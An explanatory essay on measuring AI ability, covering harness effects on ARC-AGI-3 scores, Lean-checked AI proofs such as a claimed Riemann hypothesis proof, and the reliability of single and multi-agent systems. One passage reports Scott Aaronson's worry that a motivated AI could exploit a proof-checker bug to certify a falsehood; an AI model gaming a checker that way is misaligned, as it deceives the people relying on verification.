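François Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, skill at a task shows little intelligence if it comes from long practice. In his first set of ARC puzzles, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid into the other. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps, and people took about 300 seconds on an average puzzle instead of 30. The winner of that year's competition scored 24% with a small model trained partly on artificial examples. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored about 85%.

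*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suggests that such scores partly reflect training on very many similar puzzles. The foundation gave Gemini a puzzle as a grid of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles.

The new test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the previous competition, calls this the first major change of format since 2019. The player is told only to win, and has to work out the controls, the rules and even what counts as winning, then carry out a plan. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. When the test came out in March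 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

The score rewards players who need few actions. If a typical successful human completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with the level number as the weight. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions, and an AI takes 10 actions on each of the first two and 20 on each of the next two, then fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

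(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 32%.

ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game when it scores a model. Between two moves, a model may write thousands of words of reasoning, or run a simulation if its harness allows that, without lowering its score.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra greatly raised the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on 55 games not open to the public, the model's best results were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another called the provider adapter. The standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to include in its visible replies. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grows too long, it condenses the record instead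 of dropping the oldest part. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the other.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed long records. The official harness showed the model its past moves and brief notes but discarded the reasoning behind them, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. Once the record was long enough, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra support its explanation.

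Astra's results at different reasoning settings also fit this pattern. With the provider adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with its separate reasoning turned off. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did worse with a low level of reasoning (17.5%) than with none (35.2%). ARC Prize does not explain this, but a model with no private reasoning may reason in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps. At the low setting, it would do some of that reasoning in private, and the harness would not keep it.

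Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Why the human scores differ

Press reports also give very different figures for human performance, including 100% and 48%, but these figures measure different things. The human baseline that defines the scoring has changed too.

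The 100% means that for every game, at least two people out of a panel of about ten completed all the levels at their first attempt. A typical person may not be able to complete every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one of the games completed it, but only two of fourteen completed another.

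The 48% is OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score on the public games under the efficiency formula. Testers had 90 minutes and tried about nine games each. The foundation paid them mainly for their time, plus $5 for each game they completed. They therefore had little reason to persist with a hard game, and a patient person would probably score higher.

The baseline h in the formula was originally the second-best player's action count, as The Decoder reported at launch. ARC Prize later replaced it with the median action count among people who completed the level, because one lucky run could otherwise set the standard. The median excludes people who gave up, so it represents a typical successful player. With the provider adapter at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels.

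With its reasoning preserved, Astra therefore learned these games in fewer actions than people who also solved them. It is less clear which harness gives the fairer comparison. Human players remembered their reasoning from the previous move, as Astra could with the provider adapter. But the humans had no notepad, while Astra could keep exact records of coordinates and rules.

### Does a harness reveal intelligence or supply it?

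A harness that only stops a model from forgetting is like a student's notes, and the intelligence belongs to the model. A harness that contains a strategy for the game is more like an answer sheet. The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 includes both kinds of harness.

| Model and games | First harness | Second harness | What the second harness added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 55 non-public games | 62.7% | 99.9% | Kept reasoning, condensed records |
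| GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Kept reasoning, condensed records |
| Claude Opus 4.6, variant of game TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% | Strategies built for a few other games |
| Claude Opus 4.6, game BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% | The same strategies |

The first two rows support the view that harnesses reveal ability. The added software contains no information about the games or advice on how to play them, so anything the model worked out about the rules came from the model itself.

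The last two rows are from an experiment in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. One harness took Claude Opus 4.6 from complete failure to near-perfect play on one game and made no difference on another. The paper concludes that the model could read the grids well enough to play but lacked a strategy, and that people had supplied one that happened to suit some games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception matters more than planning in these games. If so, harnesses may help partly by presenting the grid in a better form.

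Adding software to a model does not always improve its results. In an ARC-AGI-3 competition for small systems that run without access to commercial models, ARC Prize noted that one prize-winning entry got its best score with all of its extra components turned off.

The most impressive harness results are also the hardest to interpret. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. TNW reports that the same model also completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. Both harnesses come from companies with a product to promote. *Schema* (2026), a study of an agent that infers a game's rules by writing programs, explains that outside researchers generally have access only to the 25 public games. Anyone can study those games before designing a harness. The foundation released a program that gets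 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score can mean.

Chollet and his colleagues at the foundation therefore kept special harnesses off the official leaderboard. They wanted to measure how well a model handles something it was not prepared for, and a score from a hand-built harness also measures the intelligence of the people who built it. They wrote that a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". They value harnesses for automating work but do not count the resulting scores as progress towards AGI.

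Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, objects that people also rely on notebooks, calculators and software, so it is not obvious why a machine should have to do without them. This is a good argument against banning all harnesses, but it does not justify task-specific ones, such as instructions for one type of game, which are of no use elsewhere. The provider adapter is much more like a notebook, which helps with almost any problem. ARC Prize now publishes results from both the standard harness and the adapter, which seems the right response.

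Astra also makes the line between model and tools less clear by building its own tools. In a further test, ARC Prize gave it a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. People provided the place to run code, but Astra decided which programs to write. Kannegieter said tool access could not supply this kind of judgement. Astra showed it in games with fixed rules and feedback that quickly revealed wrong predictions, and it may be much harder to show in a company or a laboratory.

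Before launching the test, researchers at Chollet's foundation expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more actions than people do. The result counts against that prediction, and they now say that once a leading model has learned the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human. They do not regard Astra as AGI. The games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, and Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, thinks the main remaining gap is invention.

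### When models absorb the harness

Developers eventually build some of what harnesses provide into the models themselves. Step-by-step reasoning began as a way for outside researchers to prompt GPT-3, and OpenAI later trained it into o1, its first reasoning model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper recounts this history and predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will also be built into models.

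The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that this is happening. In the standard harness, which supplies no strategy, the best score rose from 0.5% in the spring to 30% in July and 62.7% in September. Astra in the standard harness also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol did with its reasoning preserved, even though Astra was playing the non-public games, which the foundation designed to be harder. The newer model, without that help, did better than the older model with it. Astra still gained 37 points from the adapter, so it had not absorbed everything. Some functions, such as exact arithmetic and finding current information, may never move into the weights. (Whether a model can learn lastingly from its own experience is a separate problem, since both ARC harnesses preserve information only within a game.)

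Absorption makes it harder to dismiss the gains as the work of harness designers, but it doesn't fully show where the intelligence came from. A developer can generate thousands of practice games similar to ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them, which moves the human help from the harness to the training data. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with the two earlier tests. It keeps most of the new games private and makes them unlike the public ones, which reduces the problem but can't rule it out.

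A similar jump on unrelated tests would be one sign of a general improvement, but the evidence at Astra's launch was mixed. Astra hallucinated much less than its predecessor on one knowledge test and did better at long office tasks, according to TNW, but it only matched its predecessor's overall score on the Intelligence Index, a collection of varied tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. It also did worse on some tests of banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

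## How did language models with proof checkers solve famous open problems?

GPT-6 Astra could correct its programs for the ARC-AGI-3 games because playing the games soon exposed wrong predictions. In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean are an even better source of correction. In 2026, people working with language models announced solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and in November one such collaboration proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results are some of the best evidence that an added component can make up for a language model's unreliability, but they come from the field where such a component works best.

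### Proposing, checking and revising

A model proposes all or part of a proof, a checker looks for errors, and the model uses the checker's report to revise the proposal. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model might write the numbers as 2j and 2k and claim that they add up to 2jk. Lean, a proof checker, would reject that line and show the equation it could not confirm. The model might then try 2(j + k), which Lean would accept.

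Lean treats a statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type in other programming languages, and a proof as an object of that type. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks that the object has the right type. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this check with the statistical way a language model works. The kernel applies the same fixed rules to every proof, whether it came from a professor or from a language model after many guesses.

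How much the loop achieves depends heavily on the checker. If one independent attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 10,000 attempts will contain about ten right answers, and at least one with a probability of about 99.995%. Now suppose that the checker accepts all the right answers but also 1% of the failures. It will pass about 10 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct. In general, if a share p of the attempts is right and the checker wrongly accepts a share f of the others, the proportion of accepted answers that are correct is

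p / (p + f(1 − p)).

Adding a second checker with the same error rate would raise the proportion of accepted answers that are correct from 9% to about 91%, if the two made mistakes independently. A better model would help as much. If one attempt in ten were right, about 92% of the answers accepted by a single checker with a 1% error rate would be correct. On a much harder problem, where one attempt in a million is right, the same checker would pass about 10,000 wrong answers for every right one.

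Checking each step separately helps most with long proofs. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. The chance of getting all 20 right in a single attempt is 10⁻²⁰. If Lean checks each step before the model goes on to the next, the model needs about ten attempts per step, or about 200 in total. This assumes that someone has already chosen the 20 steps, which is often most of the work in a hard problem. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it will help complete the proof.

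### From FunSearch to Navier–Stokes

In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a similar loop without formal proofs. A language model wrote short programs, other software ran and scored them, and the best went back into the prompt as examples for the next round. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, while the largest set known before had 496. In 2025, AlphaEvolve extended the method to longer programs and found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

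AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, worked in Lean and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. Google's AI co-mathematician, which followed in 2026, is meant to work alongside a mathematician.

Famous open problems, unlike Olympiad problems, have no known solutions, and many also lack a way for a program to score partial success, which FunSearch and AlphaEvolve needed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, a language model first solved a fairly famous open problem in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Lean FRO, the non-profit that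 develops Lean, lists a 1.2-million-line formal proof of this result from July, made with a human in the loop. In October OpenAI released further results all at once, 706 by Understanding AI's count.

OpenAI's most prominent claim came in September and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The open problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. A proof that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it would settle the problem, as would an example of a smooth flow that breaks down, with or without a smooth outside force.

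OpenAI said about 10,000 agents had solved the problem in 88 hours, according to Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu*. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the work cost $15 million and solved part of the problem. If these figures describe the same run, it used about 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent, at roughly $17 an hour. Almost a month after the release, mathematicians were still checking whether the proof was correct, according to Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*.

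On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper on the same equations. They claim that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without an outside force. Understanding AI calls their result stronger than OpenAI's, presumably because OpenAI's example relies on an outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported in late November that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on. Neither Navier–Stokes result therefore had the kind of public confirmation that the Riemann hypothesis received within a day.

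### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for complex numbers s with a real part above 1, and mathematicians extend it to other values of s in a standard way. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. About one in every ln x whole numbers near x is prime, which gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by much more than √x. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the estimate would be off by at most about two trillion.

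Anthropic tried to solve the problem in the summer but failed. Live Science reports that Jarred Sumner, who ran the attempt, gave the problem to an unreleased version of Claude, which tried over 600 approaches. Claude did make progress on a related problem. Youness Lamzouri, a specialist at the University of Lorraine, then confirmed that progress by a more intuitive method and took it further.

By October, AI had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis: no zero of the zeta function, apart from those at negative even numbers, lies more than 3/8 from the line where Riemann expected the rest to be. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) that this result already had most of the consequences for number theory of a full proof.

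Alpöge had already announced several results with Claude that year, including a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*. He began serious work on the Riemann hypothesis on 6 October and tried several approaches. The decisive combination of ideas came on 15 November and a more general result the next day, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that the timeline in Alpöge's note starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October. If so, the work built partly on another company's AI mathematics.

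According to his note, Alpöge chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and steered the work towards the corresponding case of the full problem. The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a version of the hypothesis in which mathematical objects called function fields replace the ordinary numbers. Stepanov had to limit how many solutions an equation could have. He built a function that is zero to a high order m at every solution, just as x² is zero to order 2 at x = 0. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros when each counts as many times as its order, so the equation has at most d/m solutions.

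Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this order, because finding one would require something like differentiating a whole number. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed using √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

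He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In a footnote, he said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", Hindustan Times reports. We have only his account, and his employer, which sells Claude, had begun trading on the stock market the day before he published it. But a mathematician also has strong reasons not to understate his own share in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

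### What the checkers certified

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note and no ordinary paper. The code builds on Mathlib, the main Lean mathematics library, which has just over two million lines. In a joint statement on 21 November, quoted by Mint (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified "both the statement and the proof" as correct.

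They had to check the statement because a valid Lean proof establishes only the theorem written in the code, and someone could write down an easier theorem by accident or on purpose. In this case a suitable statement already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described adding one to Mathlib before anyone had a proof. It is short enough to read:

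```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not a negative even number or 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the function has no finite value there. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to this statement.

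Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a record of further checks. Mint, ENTER.CO and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describe the communities' own work. Together, Sutherland's checks and the communities' work covered the main ways a Lean proof can mislead.

| Possible fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is not the Riemann hypothesis | Two comparison tools | It matches Mathlib's statement |
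| The proof assumes something unproved | A list of the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| A step does not follow | Lean's kernel, run on every file | No errors |
| The kernel has a bug | Separately written checkers | They accept the proof |
| The files contain malicious code | Checks on an exported copy that cannot run code | The checkers accept the copy |

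The separate checkers matter because past bugs in Lean's kernel have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a flaw to "prove" something false, though he saw no sign of that here. As in the calculation above, independent checkers help because programs written separately are unlikely to share a bug. According to Mint, two of the programs, con-leche and con-ron, also have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

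Sutherland's checks also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Unwire.hk points out that this does not settle the same question for every kind of L-function.

By November, Aaronson had noticed that mathematicians had retracted several AI results without Lean proofs but none with them. This evidence is informal, but it is about the closest anyone has to a comparison of the same kind of work with and without a checker. But CzechCrunch reports that some Lean proofs released by OpenAI didn't properly match the original question or made problematic assumptions, which Lean's kernel cannot detect by itself.

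### A proof that nobody understands yet

Many reports said that the full argument ran to 250,000 pages, a figure that Alpöge later apologised for and said was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Even that may be far longer than necessary. According to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, one team has compressed the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. Alpöge said that the code was "full of garbage" and that he expected someone to find a simpler route.

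Rubinstein has circulated a draft explanation of the methods, and Alpöge has promised to write the argument out properly. For now, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but not why. Almost none of them had doubted it, and many care more about why. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book and doesn't claim to have written it in the usual sense.

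De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people understanding, so Alpöge's code is not really a proof. Their definition fits what mathematicians want from their subject. But it has little bearing on whether the system did something people had failed to do, because everyone who had tried since 1859 also wanted a valid derivation of any kind.

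The missing explanation also matters for judging machine intelligence, because explaining a proof well is a cognitive task. So far, the collaboration has succeeded only at the part of the work that Lean could check. This may be because no program can check whether an explanation is clear, though a good explanation written mainly by a model would be evidence against that. Six weeks may also have been too short to both prove the result and explain it well, and Alpöge said he had assumed he couldn't produce anything readable anyway.

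The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said people would need a long time to reach "a place of real understanding". He later said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

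A person working without AI may also have solved the problem. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years and released a 940-page draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement, though he says it is not fit for submission. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers the draft credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. If the draft holds up, the combined system's advantage over an unaided person was mainly speed.

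### Who or what deserves the credit?

The proof drew on a mathematician's judgement, a language model, and symbolic software that people had spent years building. Gary Marcus stresses the judgement and the software. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that it depended heavily on Lean and on Mathlib, to which hundreds of people or more contributed.

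Neural networks learn patterns from data, while symbolic programs apply explicit rules to explicit facts. Marcus has argued for thirty years that neither is really enough on its own. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he says the recent success of systems that combine the two, which he calls neurosymbolic, proves this.

Alpöge gives much more weight to what the model had learned. Lean's kernel only accepts or rejects proofs, so it could not have proposed a chain of √X theta lifts, and a search through random strings of symbols would never have reached one. Mathlib supplied definitions and known theorems, as a library does for a human mathematician, but the new code is more than eight times as long as Mathlib. Lean's role was also very different from that of the symbolic software in a traditional chess computer, which chooses the moves.

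Marcus is right that the system was a hybrid and that nobody would trust 17 million lines of argument without Lean. His case is weaker if he means that the symbolic part did the reasoning. The retractions that Aaronson mentions suggest that models also produce new mathematics without Lean, but more of it is wrong. Marcus agrees with supporters of combined systems that a language model needs other components, but he doubts that components like Lean exist for most of what people do.

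The human contribution is harder to estimate. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". In the summer, Claude tried hundreds of approaches without a specialist in charge and failed, but the autumn attempt with Alpöge succeeded. That suggests his choice of direction mattered a good deal. But the comparison was not controlled, because results published in between had brought the goal closer and Alpöge may have used a better version of the model. Nobody has reported giving the same model the same starting point without him.

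### What carries over to other fields

Some people took the proof as a sign of superintelligence, but Marcus compares it to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which impressed people but changed little outside chess. The comparison is limited because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude can also attempt other tasks, such as writing software and answering questions about law.

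Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, expects the methods to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". That already includes some useful work beyond pure mathematics. According to Lean FRO, Microsoft Research has described using Lean to verify cryptographic software that is in production. But someone still has to state what the software should do. Mathematicians had agreed on the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and two tools could match Alpöge's theorem to it. Few customers can describe the program they want nearly that precisely.

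In medicine, the closest equivalent to a proof checker is a clinical trial, which can take years, tests only one or a few treatments at a time and sometimes produces a wrong result. A system cannot run 10,000 trials to find the ten treatments that work. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis does not help anyone negotiate a better contract. A negotiation may have no test at all, because nobody can replay the meeting with a different opening offer.

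Supporters reasonably reply that the model itself may improve. Where checkers are poor, the proportion of correct answers depends mainly on p, the share of attempts that are right before any checking. If practice on problems with reliable checkers, such as those in mathematics, also raises p on other problems, it could make the model better at work such as contracts.

Experiments give this reply partial support. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models trained for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other kinds of task. They then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities. Leading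 developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the more favourable result probably describes their models better. However, Qwen3-14B is small, and the tests outside mathematics mostly had definite answers too.

The mixed scores at Astra's launch are consistent with some transfer, but with gains well short of those in mathematics and games. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A program can check the wedding's budget and seating plan, but not a guess about whether two uncles will argue if they sit together. Most professional work is a similar mixture. A combined system can search extensively on the checkable parts, but it must rely largely on the model's own judgement for the rest.

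## Do many agents together achieve more than one?

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually fail at a long job if nobody catches its mistakes. It completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Groups of agents might do better by checking one another's work or dividing it among specialists. How much they could gain depends partly on how single agents fail.

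### How success falls with length

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simple model of METR's results. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person, so its success rate falls like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample. If h is the agent's half-life, meaning the task length at which it succeeds half the time, it completes a task of length t with probability

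2^(−t/h).

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a two-hour task 25% of the time and a four-hour task 6% of the time. It is 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 19 minutes, and 99% reliable only on those under a minute. Ord thought the pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part means failing the task, and that agents seldom recover from mistakes.

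The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer adjustable number. But it implies that tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time, while *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. The model fitted the results for people less well. People completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, from which the model would predict 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, although Ord points out that a mixture of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern.

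In February 2026, Ord changed his mind. A new analysis of METR's data allowed the risk of failure to change during a task, and for every model the estimated risk fell as the task went on. The difference matters most when users need high reliability. If an agent completes half of all ten-hour tasks, a constant risk implies that it is 99% reliable on tasks of up to about nine minutes. The falling risk that Ord describes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* implies a limit of about half a minute. He considers such estimates deeply uncertain, because another curve fits the data equally well and gives a very different answer.

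Groups would be at a disadvantage if an agent's risk of failure fell as it worked through a task. *On Economics of ASI Agents*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that each new agent that takes over part of a task starts again at the high early risk, so a single agent that retries would do better. But METR's curve cannot show that the risk falls within a task, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. It completes about 75% of 10-minute tasks, 62% of 20-minute tasks and 47% of 100-minute tasks. Its success rate declines more slowly as tasks get longer because nearly all the long tasks it completes are of the easier kind, even though its risk within each task never changes.

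Repeated runs give more information. Completing a ten-minute task twice is as hard as completing one similar 20-minute task if the risk is constant, but harder if the risk falls. Zhao found a rising risk for five leading models in METR's older data, but the results from the newer data depend on how METR estimated the human times. The method also relies on assumptions that nobody can check with these data.

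A more direct test is to vary the length of the same kind of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this in 10,664 runs, and steady compounding fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply. The study compared only three shapes of curve, none with a falling risk, so it could not have detected that pattern. For now, steady compounding is a reasonable starting assumption.

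### Splitting a task and voting on each step

A group of agents can stop errors from compounding by correcting them before the next step. Suppose several copies of a model answer the same step independently, each is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer is plausible. Software counts their answers as votes until one answer leads by k votes.

For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins with probability

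1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the odds of choosing the right answer at each step are about 970,000 to one, so a 1,000-step task succeeds about 99.9% of the time with only about three model calls per step. Voting on complete answers would be impractical, because only one attempt in 23,000 would be right and the group would need around 70,000 attempts to get three correct ones. For a million steps, the chance of success is 36% with k = 3 and 99% with k = 4.

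Majority voting lowers accuracy if the model is usually wrong. If a model has a 40% chance of answering correctly and votes three times independently, the right answer wins a majority only 35% of the time.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used many calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. Several calls worked on the same move, and each answer counted as a vote. Once one answer led by three votes, software passed its position to the next call. The system made every move correctly.

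The researchers supplied the strategy for solving the puzzle in every prompt, decided what counted as a step, and specified how to write down each position. They also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more often wrong. Without these rules, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than if errors had been independent. Even with the rules, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

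Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that the group solved a problem that a single agent could not. The advantage exists only if the single agent has to write out every move itself. With an interpreter, it could run the five-line program for the puzzle. The researchers deliberately excluded tools to study how reliably models carry out instructions, which they distinguish from insight into what to do. They have begun to let agents split up tasks themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. But multiplication, too, has a well-known method and steps with definite answers. The experiment shows that many unreliable calls can form a very reliable process, but people devised the plan.

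### Where groups helped and where they hurt

Most jobs are not already divided into a million small steps. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested groups of agents on less neatly divided work, using 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and groups had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

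In an independent group, agents worked separately, and software joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised group, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised group, the agents debated each other. In a hybrid group, there was a coordinator, but agents could also message each other directly. The table gives average success rates for the two simplest kinds of group.

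| Task | One agent | Independent group | Group with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Groups of agents that debated scored slightly higher than single agents on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). Across all tasks and arrangements, groups did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

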